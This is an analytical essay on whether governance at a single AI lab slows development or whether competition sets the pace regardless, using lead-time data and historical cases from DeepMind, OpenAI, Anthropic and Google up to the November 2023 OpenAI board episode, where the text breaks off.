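# Whether governance at a single AI lab changes the pace of development, or competition sets it regardless

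## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A small number of developers, called labs, make the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies are close behind. These labs sell similar products, hire from the same pool of researchers and compete for the same chips. They differ a good deal in their governance arrangements, meaning the rules on who owns them, who appoints their boards, what purpose they must serve and who can halt their work. A governance shock is a sudden change in these rules, or a conflict among the people who hold power under them.

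Founders, investors and safety advocates have worked hard on lab governance, partly in the hope that a well-designed board would slow a lab down when that was wise. That hope depends on whether a change at one lab alters that lab's pace and, separately, whether it slows the frontier as a whole. A board could hold its own lab back for a year, and the world could still get the same capability from another lab only a few weeks later than it otherwise would have. If that is the usual outcome, unilateral restraint (one lab slowing down while its rivals remain free to continue) achieves little, and people who want a slower frontier would do better to seek a common rule (a speed limit that binds every frontier lab).

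### Kinds of governance arrangement

Six kinds recur in the history of the field:

- Nonprofit control: a charity's board governs a company. The OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI's for-profit company since the restructuring of October 2025, and an earlier nonprofit board did so before that.
- Capped profit: investors can earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond it goes to the nonprofit. OpenAI adopted this form in 2019, with a cap of 100 times for its first investors.
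- Public benefit corporation: directors of a for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one.
- Trust: a body without a financial stake holds rights to elect directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does this.
- Founder control: one person holds a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has that position at Meta.
- Division of a large company: the lab has a parent and no shareholders of its own. Google DeepMind sits inside Alphabet.

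Labs combine legal structures. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust, and OpenAI's for-profit company is now a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit. An outsider can therefore learn fairly little about pace from the legal label. Who has the power to stop a training run or a release matters more, as does whether those people can use it without losing their money, their staff or their seats.

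### The two views and what they predict

On the governance view, a lab's own rules and leaders affect the pace of development. At each lab, a few people decide how much computing capacity to spend on the next model, when the model is safe enough for staff to use, and when to release it. The market limits these choices but doesn't fully determine them, so changing who decides, or what they must consider, can change what the lab does. Very few labs are at the frontier, so each one's decisions also account for a large share of frontier development.

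In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that knowledge about AI leaks so readily that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. They are law professors writing about the United States and China, and they do not discuss boards or trusts. But the mechanism they describe should work between any two developers, and if it does, a cautious leader also slows its competitors.

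On the competition view, rivals, customers and investors set the pace of development no matter who runs a lab. A lab that is slower than its rivals expects to lose business, researchers, investment and standing. This expectation is competitive pressure, and it affects cautious leaders as well as reckless ones, because a safety-minded lab that falls behind the frontier also loses most of its influence over how others build. There is also a selection effect, since labs whose rules really prevented them from moving fast would not be at the frontier to be studied. The governance arrangements that survive there are therefore probably ones that give way when they would slow the lab down.

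The view that competition sets the pace has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, competitive pressure keeps the lab from slowing down. In the weak version, the lab does slow down, but rivals make up for it and the frontier advances at the same pace. If a lab actually slowed for several months, that would refute the strong version but not the weak one.

One test is what happens after a shock that puts more cautious people in charge of a lab. If governance affects the pace of development, the lab should train, deploy or release more slowly for as long as they stay in charge, and progress at the frontier should be delayed if the lab was leading. If competition sets the pace regardless, the disruption should be short, after which either the lab returns to its old pace or its backers change the rules or the people in charge. If neither happens, customers and staff should drift to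 competitors.

Now suppose the shock removes a constraint, for instance a cap on investors' returns. The governance view predicts that the lab gains speed relative to its rivals. The strong competition view predicts almost no change, because the lab was already moving as fast as its money and chips allowed. (A defender could reply that the new rules bring in more money, but then the rules did matter.)

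Both views are consistent with a lab slowing for a few weeks after any upheaval, so that would be weak evidence for either. A lab that was still slower a year later, under the same rules and still near the frontier, would better distinguish between them.

### Lab pace and frontier pace

Lab pace is how fast one developer trains, uses internally and releases more capable models, and each of these activities can speed up or slow down separately. Frontier pace is how fast the best capability available from any developer rises.

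The distinction between the pace of releases and the pace of research matters most when a lab finishes a model and holds it back. Its researchers can still use the model to write code, run experiments and generate training data for a successor, and chips that would have served customers can go to research. Holding back a release can therefore leave the pace of the lab's research unchanged or even increase it. A pause in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, slows development immediately, but customers notice nothing for months, until around the date when the next model would have been ready.

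Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find software vulnerabilities autonomously. By then, partners in its Project Glasswing programme had already been using the model to find and fix bugs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing does not prove that Mythos found them, but it suggests that a model can have large effects before its public release.

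Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that leading labs do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Anyone who judges labs by their public releases will therefore miss some of what the labs can do.

### What one lab's delay does to the frontier

Some simple arithmetic goes a long way here. Suppose the leading lab would reach some level of capability on a certain date, and the next developer would reach it a time L later. L is the leader's lead. Now the leader delays by D, and nobody else changes anything. The world gets the capability from whichever developer arrives first, so:

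delay to the frontier = the smaller of D and L

Suppose the leading lab is three months ahead of the next developer. If it delays by six weeks, which is how long Anthropic put off its next training run in November 2026, it still reaches the next level of capability first, and the frontier is delayed by six weeks. If it delays by twelve months, the next developer reaches that level first, so the frontier is delayed by only three months and the lab is behind for the other nine.

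A delay at a lab that is not leading does not delay the frontier, because another lab gets there first anyway. The same is true if only one of two exactly tied labs delays. If the two leading labs wait together, they can delay the frontier by up to the leader's lead over the third lab, rather than only by L, its lead over the second. This is the basic case for wider agreements.

On these assumptions, the leader's own decision sets the frontier for delays shorter than L, and competition sets it for longer ones, so each view is right for some delays. The assumptions are crude, though, and need at least three corrections.

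The lead that outsiders observe can badly understate how much the frontier would slip if the leader waited, because rivals learn from the leader. Suppose a competitor would need time I to reach the new level independently, but only time C to copy it once the leader's model is out. The observed lead is the smaller of I and C. If the leader waits for time D, copying cannot start until the model is out, so the frontier slips by the smaller of D and I. With I at nine months and C at three, the observed lead is three months, but a twelve-month delay holds the frontier back by nine.

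The best example is OpenAI's o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. According to Arbel and Tokson, OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked at scale, and competitors redirected their efforts towards it. Four months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, its own capable reasoning model. Nobody knows how long DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had not released o1.

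Developers can also copy a model more directly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax that involved more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A lab that postpones a training run prevents outsiders from distilling the model it would have produced, but they can still distil the models it continues to sell. Some technical leads last longer. Arbel and Tokson cite extreme ultraviolet lithography (used to make advanced chips) and stealth aircraft, where leads have held for decades because they depend on industrial capacity and manufacturing know-how.

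When a lab slows down, some of its resources may move to competitors. Researchers who want to work on the newest models may leave, customers may spend their money elsewhere, and other developers can buy the chips that the lab does not. If this brings the next developer forward by one month, the three-month lead shrinks to two, and a twelve-month delay now holds the frontier back by two months. The six-week delay still counts in full, because the competitor would have to come forward by about seven weeks before that delay lost any of its effect. Short delays by a clear leader are therefore fairly robust to this objection.

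When one lab slows down, its rivals may speed up because they see a chance to take first place, or slow down too because the lab they feared most has done so. Researchers use formal models of AI races to study which reaction is more likely and under what conditions. A delay at the second-place lab counts for zero in the basic arithmetic, but it can still affect the pace of development, because a leader that feels less pursued may take more time over its own next step.

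Delaying one release may slow the frontier only temporarily. A lab that holds a model back for six weeks of further research may release a better one at the end, and its next model may still come out on the original date. A lasting reduction in pace would need repeated delays, or a delay to something that later work depends on.

### How short leads are

The test therefore depends on the size of L. The most useful public evidence is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI used more than 50 benchmarks for its mid-2026 analysis of leads, and it requires at least four results before it scores a model. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

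OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 leading models up to June 2026. Epoch AI found that these 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks and that none led for 100 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times.

Seven weeks is probably too low an estimate of L. Epoch counted models, so when a lab replaced its own best model, one period at the top ended and another began. A later list of Epoch's scores also has 17 record-setting models over those months, but first place passed from one developer to another only nine times. OpenAI held first place from 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026 with four successive models.

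What the delay arithmetic needs is the time until a different developer reached the same score. That can be worked out from the dates and scores that Epoch AI publishes:

| Model | Released | Days until any model beat it | Days until another developer matched it | Matched by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 96 | 130 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 55 | 216 | Gemini 3 Pro |
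| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 61 | 103 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | November 2025 | 23 | 23 | GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 56 | 126 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 49 | 96 | Claude Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 47 | 47 | Claude Fable 5 |

Across the twelve record-setting models from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro, the median time to a match is a little over three months, calculated here from Epoch's scores. That is roughly double the median time at the top, which Epoch puts at seven weeks. A three-month lead is therefore a reasonable working assumption for the recent past, though individual cases range from about two weeks to seven months.

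No single row can support a strong conclusion, because the scores are estimates and small differences in them determine the dates.

 xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after 84 days, far inside any margin of error, yet the table credits o3 with a lead of 216. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks. In the scores that Epoch AI used in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 days, where the later list gives 126 days and a different model. Unreleased models are missing altogether. And the choice of index matters: in September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, had Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level at 53 on its own index, which would put L at about zero.

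The lag between the frontier and the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long the closed labs could hold a capability back even if they all waited together. Epoch AI found that this lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, up from three in its October 2025 analysis. The method favors open-weight models, because it counts a model as having caught up unless the older leader is significantly better. The lag is six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the leader, and about seven if the average gap of 8 points is divided by the frontier's usual gain of 14 points a year.

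Newer figures mostly fall at the longer end. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning (September 2026) and six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Public benchmarks may also understate the lag, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compares them with private tests. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

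These lags all arose while followers could study the leaders' products, so they too may understate how long followers would need on their own. Even a short delay can be useful. AISI treats the cyber lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

One test is to compare a lab's pace before and after a sudden change in governance, but the result is hard to interpret because competition often causes such changes. A lab that runs short of money may loosen its rules to attract investors, then use the money to train larger models sooner. Its pace rises after the rules change, but the need to keep up with rivals caused both. A lab may also adopt stricter rules and slow down because it already has a comfortable lead.

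Other events can also be mistaken for the effects of a change in governance. After reasoning models arrived in September 2024, Epoch's frontier rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Almost any lab that changed its board or ownership around then would seem to have sped up afterwards, whatever the new directors wanted.

Comparing the lab with its rivals over the same months removes some of this, but there are only a handful of frontier labs, and a shock to one affects the others. If customers and researchers leave the lab for a rival, the lab slows and the rival speeds up, so the difference between them exaggerates the effect of the shock. If the rival instead slows down in response, the difference hides the effect.

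Labs also keep their plans secret. Measuring a delay requires knowing the date a lab would otherwise have met, and outsiders seldom know it. A lab can present a technical setback as caution, or drop a planned training run without telling anyone. Training takes months, so the effects of a decision made during a crisis may become public only long after the crisis has ended, when they are hard to separate from the effects of later events.

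Even if the dates were known exactly, the effects at issue would be small compared with the index's margin of error. Six weeks of progress at the frontier amounts to about 1.6 ECI points, while the 90% confidence interval around a recent top score, such as GPT-5.5 Pro's, spans about six points. A flat line or an unbroken trend in the index after a shock therefore cannot show that a six-week delay had no effect.

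Better evidence has to come from the details of each case. Shocks that began with a personal or legal dispute are more informative than those that began with a need for money, because competition is less likely to have caused them. Records of what a lab did with its training runs and chips are better evidence than release dates. It also helps to know whether customers, staff and investors left in the weeks after a shock, since the competition view depends on them leaving, or on leaders giving way because they expected them to.

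## 2014 to early 2023: founding missions, the need for capital and the release of ChatGPT

The people who founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic expected AI to become powerful enough to be dangerous, but decided to build it anyway. They reasoned, roughly, that somebody would build it in any case, and that a lab with the right mission could set a careful pace where an ordinary company would not. For this to work, the lab had to stay near the frontier and keep its mission once staying there became expensive.

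### DeepMind's talks with Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. As part of the deal, Google agreed to the founders' request for an ethics board, but it still held all the legal power, and DeepMind's managers spent years trying to change that.

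Singh (2021), drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, writes in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that the options DeepMind wanted included a partial spinout from Google and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. Either would presumably have given people outside Google some say over DeepMind's work. Alphabet, Google's parent company, called off the talks in late April 2021, and oversight went to an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives. Such a board can stop a risky project, but most of its members work for the company that hopes to profit from it, so this was far from what DeepMind had asked for.

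DeepMind had little to bargain with. Some of the evidence comes from private emails among OpenAI's founders, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million before computing costs. In early 2018 he guessed that they had since doubled, but said this was cheap for Alphabet, which had earned around $20 billion in 2016. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, believed that DeepMind had rented 5,000 chips from Google Brain, Google's other AI group, for its Go-playing system AlphaGo. He had also heard that DeepMind researchers ran short of computing time whenever Brain was busy. These accounts come from rivals and may be inaccurate, but an independent DeepMind would clearly have needed someone to fund its research, and Google was the obvious candidate.

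DeepMind's governance arrangement never changed, so we can't learn from the talks whether an independent DeepMind would have moved more slowly. A defender of the governance view can fairly say that nobody tried independence. But the episode suggests that a lab has the best chance of securing independent oversight before it sells itself, when it can still walk away.

### Why OpenAI's founders decided they needed billions

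Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk in May 2015 that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed that a foundation should own the technology and that five people should govern it. Researchers would have financial upside that did not depend on what they built, so that they would have no financial reason to hurry.

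In November 2015 Altman described a planned rule that could directly affect the pace of development. The bylaws of OpenAI, the new nonprofit, would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and employment contracts would refer to the rule. It is not clear from the emails whether the final bylaws kept it. The planned rule covered only releases, so OpenAI could have trained and used a dangerous model internally without asking the board.

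OpenAI faced competitive pressure before it had announced itself. On 11 December 2015, the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. Altman wanted to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, later wrote that the founding team got a $100,000 raise the day after the launch. Musk had also insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In its public reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) said the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors.

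By mid-2017, computing costs had become the main problem. Sutskever told Musk that a large cluster of chips had once let a lab run more experiments, but not bigger ones, so a university group could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to use hundreds of chips together on a single experiment. He estimated that this had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger. OpenAI had 600 graphics chips and wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. Sutskever guessed that Google Brain had about 100,000. The immediate expansion would have cost at most about $18 million in its first year, but he expected spending to grow exponentially, perhaps to $10 billion in hardware by the time anyone built AGI.

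Donations on that scale seemed out of reach, so the founders discussed a for-profit company. Brockman reported in July 2017 that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but might not be any more. Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. In September, Sutskever and Brockman told him that these terms could give him absolute power over AGI, an outcome OpenAI existed to prevent. Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding them until they committed to staying at the nonprofit. OpenAI remained a nonprofit for another year and a half.

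Sutskever and Brockman objected to Musk's terms even though they thought working with him gave them the best chance of success. The lab's mission temporarily took priority over its need for money. However, they objected over who would control AGI, and nobody in the exchange proposed building it more slowly.

Musk's view of the nonprofit got steadily worse. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. Karpathy sent him a longer version of the argument the same day. Karpathy thought that progress came mostly from computing power, data and infrastructure, and that anyone could quickly copy a published algorithm, so a small lab that published its research might be doing free work for Google. In his view, turning OpenAI into a for-profit could bring in a lot of investment, but building a product would take attention away from research, and investors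 might push in the wrong directions. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla and pay for research with money from car sales.

Brockman wanted to expand without giving up the mission. He told Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and refuse to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". In the same email he planned custom chips, a massive data centre and growth to 900 staff by the end of 2020. Musk left the board in February 2018. In December 2018 he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately.

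Several of these people were bargaining when they wrote. Musk had reason to call the nonprofit doomed because he was offering Tesla as the alternative, and OpenAI chose which of its own emails to publish in its defence. But they all thought the lab needed far more capital, and that claim is more credible because they disagreed about almost everything else.

OpenAI needed billions of dollars to match Google. A lab willing to stay a couple of years behind, or to do safety research on other people's models, could have run on donations for much longer. OpenAI's founders ruled that out because they believed a lab that trailed would have no influence. So the competitive pressure on OpenAI was partly their own choice, though it is hard to see what else they could have chosen given their theory of how to make AI safe.

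### The charter and the profit cap

OpenAI published a charter in April 2018. According to the draft that Altman showed Musk a week earlier, OpenAI would have to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. In the draft, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

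The promise could have given a cautious leader more time without any agreement covering the whole industry. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of OpenAI and nine months ahead of the next lab. It can wait only three months before someone overtakes it if OpenAI keeps competing, but nine months if OpenAI joins it.

The charter's clause was weak in practice. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough and close enough to building AGI, and no outsider could hold it to the promise. Its main competitors promised nothing similar. Until a rival met those conditions, the charter required OpenAI to stay at the cutting edge, so the clause could not slow development in the years when the race was getting started. OpenAI had not invoked it by early 2023.

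OpenAI still needed money, and in March 2019 it announced a new company, OpenAI LP. In a draft of the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had failed to raise enough as a nonprofit and would need many billions of dollars in the coming years. OpenAI LP could sell stakes to investors and give them to employees, with returns capped at 100 times the investment for the first round. Someone who invested $10 million in that round could collect up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that. A year earlier, Altman had been considering a cap of 50 times for a handful of large companies. OpenAI expected later rounds to have lower caps than the first.

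The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and every investor and employee agreed in writing that the charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the board could also cancel all equity if safety required it.

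The cap probably did little to slow OpenAI down. Until returns reached 100 times the investment, an investor gained from every extra dollar of profit just as in any other company, and very few investments return that much. The cap mainly determined who would own the proceeds of an enormous success. The new structure affected pace more by letting in capital. OpenAI wrote in its draft that the company would continue the nonprofit's research "at increased pace and scale". Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

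OpenAI's nonprofit form limited its spending, which is evidence against the view that legal structure makes no difference. But OpenAI's leaders removed that limit as soon as it threatened the organization's place at the frontier, and OpenAI later gave up its cap on investor returns as well. Because the need for capital caused the change in rules, the faster work that followed cannot be credited to the new rules alone. This case fits both the view that governance sets the pace of development and the view that competition does, so it does little to decide between them.

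### GPT-2 and the limits of a staged release

In February 2019, a month before it announced the profit cap, OpenAI restrained itself more directly by withholding the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It described the model in a paper but at first published only a version less than a tenth the size of the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement.

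Some developers did not wait for OpenAI. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published their own model the same size as GPT-2, trained with roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. Nvidia announced that month that it had trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters, and Salesforce published one slightly larger than GPT-2 in September. But OpenAI's example persuaded at least one person to hold back. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to release his own copy of GPT-2 in June, but decided against it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere.

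OpenAI waited almost nine months to release the model, but the public got one of roughly the same kind about six months after OpenAI could have released it, which matches the delay arithmetic for a six-month lead. The case also shows that a lab that withholds a model but publishes the method has already given its followers most of what they need. The students could imitate the model without having the finished version because OpenAI's paper described what to build and roughly how.

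The delay did not slow OpenAI's research either. In May 2020 it described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The staged release gave researchers time to study misuse, and in November 2019 OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of any. Some people concluded that the caution had been unnecessary, but nine months without clear misuse, most of them with only smaller versions available, are weak evidence of what an immediate full release would have done.

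### Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI

Late in 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues to start Anthropic. A Reuters report carried by Inside Retail says that many OpenAI employees saw this as a rebuke to Altman's approach. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the group believed models would keep improving, almost without end, as developers put more computing power into them. They also believed that computing power would not give a model good values, so safety needed separate work. They trusted one another and wanted to pursue both ideas together.

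The first belief makes it hard to found a small, slow lab. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Vox in 2023 that a lack of experiments on frontier models had badly held back safety research. A lab that wants to run such experiments may have to build the models itself. Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion by then, including about $400 million from Google, and a leaked presentation showed that it wanted up to $5 billion more over two years. Within about two years of leaving OpenAI, Anthropic's founders needed large amounts of capital, as OpenAI's founders had in 2017.

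Anthropic tried to make its structure more resistant to investors. As a public benefit corporation, it had some legal protection if shareholders sued it for failing to maximise profit. Daniela Amodei, its president, told Vox that it might not be right for investors who cared only about returns. The Long-Term Benefit Trust was still only a plan in the summer of 2023, so Anthropic's founders made the previous year's decisions without it.

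In the short run, the split took experienced people away from OpenAI, which may have slowed it a little. It also created a second company that knew how to build the same kind of model and needed billions of dollars to do so. A new developer close to the frontier makes it harder for any other lab to wait. Anthropic could offset this if it waited when others would not, or if it persuaded them to adopt better safety practices. It had a chance to wait in 2022.

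### Three labs with a chatbot in 2022

By 2022 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all had language models that could hold a conversation with an ordinary user. Their technology was similar enough that the date of a public release depended largely on which company was willing to go first.

Google had waited longest to release a chatbot. Two of its researchers had built one, a forerunner of its LaMDA model, by early 2021. *Google AI in search* (2023), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, describes executives who feared that releasing it could damage Google's reputation and a search advertising business worth more than $200 billion.

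After ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean, then Google's AI chief, told employees that Google had to move more conservatively than a start-up because it faced more "reputational risk" if it gave people wrong information, Gizmodo reported. Google held back largely to protect a very profitable business, not because of a charter or an independent board.

Anthropic's stated reasons were different. The Reuters report says that Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and held it back to do safety research. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had delayed the release by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He repeated the point on a podcast in February 2026, where, according to NDTV, he said that the delay had probably gained the world a few months and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. These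 are a chief executive's recollections of a decision that reflects well on his company. His claim about the lost lead is easier to believe, since OpenAI did become the leader in consumer chatbots and Claude reached the public only in March 2023.

OpenAI was working on several versions of an AI assistant. Some employees were developing a "super-assistant", while co-founder John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. Four people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had considered a launch in March 2023, alongside the more capable GPT-4. Then, in mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, on 30 November.

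People who worked on ChatGPT remember many doubts about it. *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024) describes debates over whether to wait for GPT-4 and whether to offer a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. Facebook had just taken its Galactica model offline after it generated false research, which made releasing a public chatbot seem even riskier. Willison (2025) recalls that Altman introduced ChatGPT as an early demo, and that Brockman later told Forbes that nobody at OpenAI had been very impressed by it. These memories are compatible with the Reuters account, since OpenAI already had most of the product and the rumour seems to have determined when it was released. But Reuters relied on unnamed sources and published the claim in 2026, when the two companies were bitter rivals preparing to go public.

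OpenAI's nonprofit board apparently had no part in the decision to release ChatGPT. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in 2024 that the board learned about it from Twitter. A rule like the one Altman had proposed in 2015 might not have helped, because it would have applied only to technology that might endanger humanity, and few people at OpenAI expected a chatbot demo to matter much.

### Google's reply

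Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and, as Search Engine Land reported, asked the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help adding chatbot features to search. Microsoft put another $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023. On 6 February, Google announced a test version of Bard, a chatbot that Fortune (2023) described as powered by LaMDA. The announcement came 68 days after ChatGPT's release and one day before Microsoft planned to show a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT's technology.

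Google's hurry showed in Bard's first public demo. In a press report that the U.S. Department of Justice has posted online, a Google employee called the demo demoralising and complained that it had made the share price fall sharply. One of the managers responsible replied that Bard had not launched yet. It launched in March. Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI* describes claims that Google ignored warnings from employees and overruled an official risk assessment that same month. If those claims are right, Google still had internal checks, but its leaders were no longer willing to let them delay a release.

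Google also became more secretive. According to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, Dean told researchers at a quarterly meeting about new restrictions on publishing their work. Many of Google's best AI researchers had left for start-ups over the previous year, some of them frustrated that legal and reputational worries kept it from making obvious moves such as adding a chatbot to search. If competition sets the pace, a lab that holds back should lose staff, and Google's losses began before ChatGPT had taken any of its customers.

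In April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. DeepMind's managers, who had still been asking for more independence from Google two years earlier, were now responsible for the models on which Google's products would depend. The merger gave Hassabis more researchers and computing power, but it also made his group much harder to separate from Google.

The question came up again in August 2026, when Hassabis stepped down as head of Google DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) discussed the change in the context of Google's struggle to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Several engineers told Fortune (2026) that they feared the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down, though a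 Google spokesperson disputed this. By then Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, so closer ties to the parent company had not made the lab reliably fast.

### What the restraint of 2022 achieved

Anthropic's delay probably held back the first popular chatbot. If Claude came out in March 2023 after a delay of roughly six months, Anthropic could have released it around September 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, so the public waited two or three months longer than it might have. That fits Amodei's "few months", although a model trained in early 2022 might have been ready sooner, in which case the public waited longer. Anthropic lost customers during the rest of its delay, from December to March, but the public could already use ChatGPT.

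Anthropic's decision to wait delayed the race compared with an early release of Claude, but its founding may have hastened the race. If Reuters is right about the rumour, and if OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4, the existence of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months. Both estimates are uncertain, because March 2023 was only one date that OpenAI had considered, and some other company might have released a successful chatbot that winter.

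Google's case is harder to explain with the competition view. Google had a chatbot at least 20 months before ChatGPT and kept it from the public, even though some of its researchers wanted to release it. That early system was surely worse than ChatGPT, so Google did not necessarily delay the technology by 20 months. But its executives could have released it during that period and chose not to. Waiting became unacceptable to them only after OpenAI had shown how many people wanted a chatbot. Competitive pressure therefore seems to depend on what rivals have already done as well as what they are able to do.

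Two of the three labs held a product back, which is evidence against the strong version of the competition view, that labs cannot slow down at all. The weak version fits the events better, because OpenAI made up for most of their restraint. But Altman could have kept to a later date for ChatGPT, at the risk of coming second, and his decision to release it that November changed Google's plans within weeks. According to an article carried by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, ChatGPT probably pushed other companies to deploy their own models.

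A single lab can bring forward the date when the public gets a new kind of product by releasing it early, but delaying that date requires every lab that is able to release the product to wait. One impatient chief executive can therefore have more influence over the timetable than two cautious ones, even if all three have the same control over their own labs.

ChatGPT had much less effect on the frontier of capability in its first months. OpenAI was already developing GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, the month in which it had considered launching ChatGPT. Google and Anthropic also released chatbots that month, but GPT-4 then kept its long lead on Epoch AI's index. Labs could choose to move a launch by weeks or months, but catching up with a better model took most of a year. ChatGPT probably had a larger effect on frontier pace later, through the capital its success attracted, though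 nobody can say with much confidence how soon that money would have arrived if OpenAI had waited until March.

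## November 2023: the removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive

On Friday 17 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday night he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had lost their seats. The founders had argued for years about how to keep the nonprofit in control of the company, and this was the first time its board used that control against the person running the lab.

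Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, which went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late and that the judge dismissed his claims. The court therefore never ruled on whose account of that week was right. GeekWire, whose reporters reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, cautions that Musk's side selected many of them to support his claims.

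### What the board had the power to do

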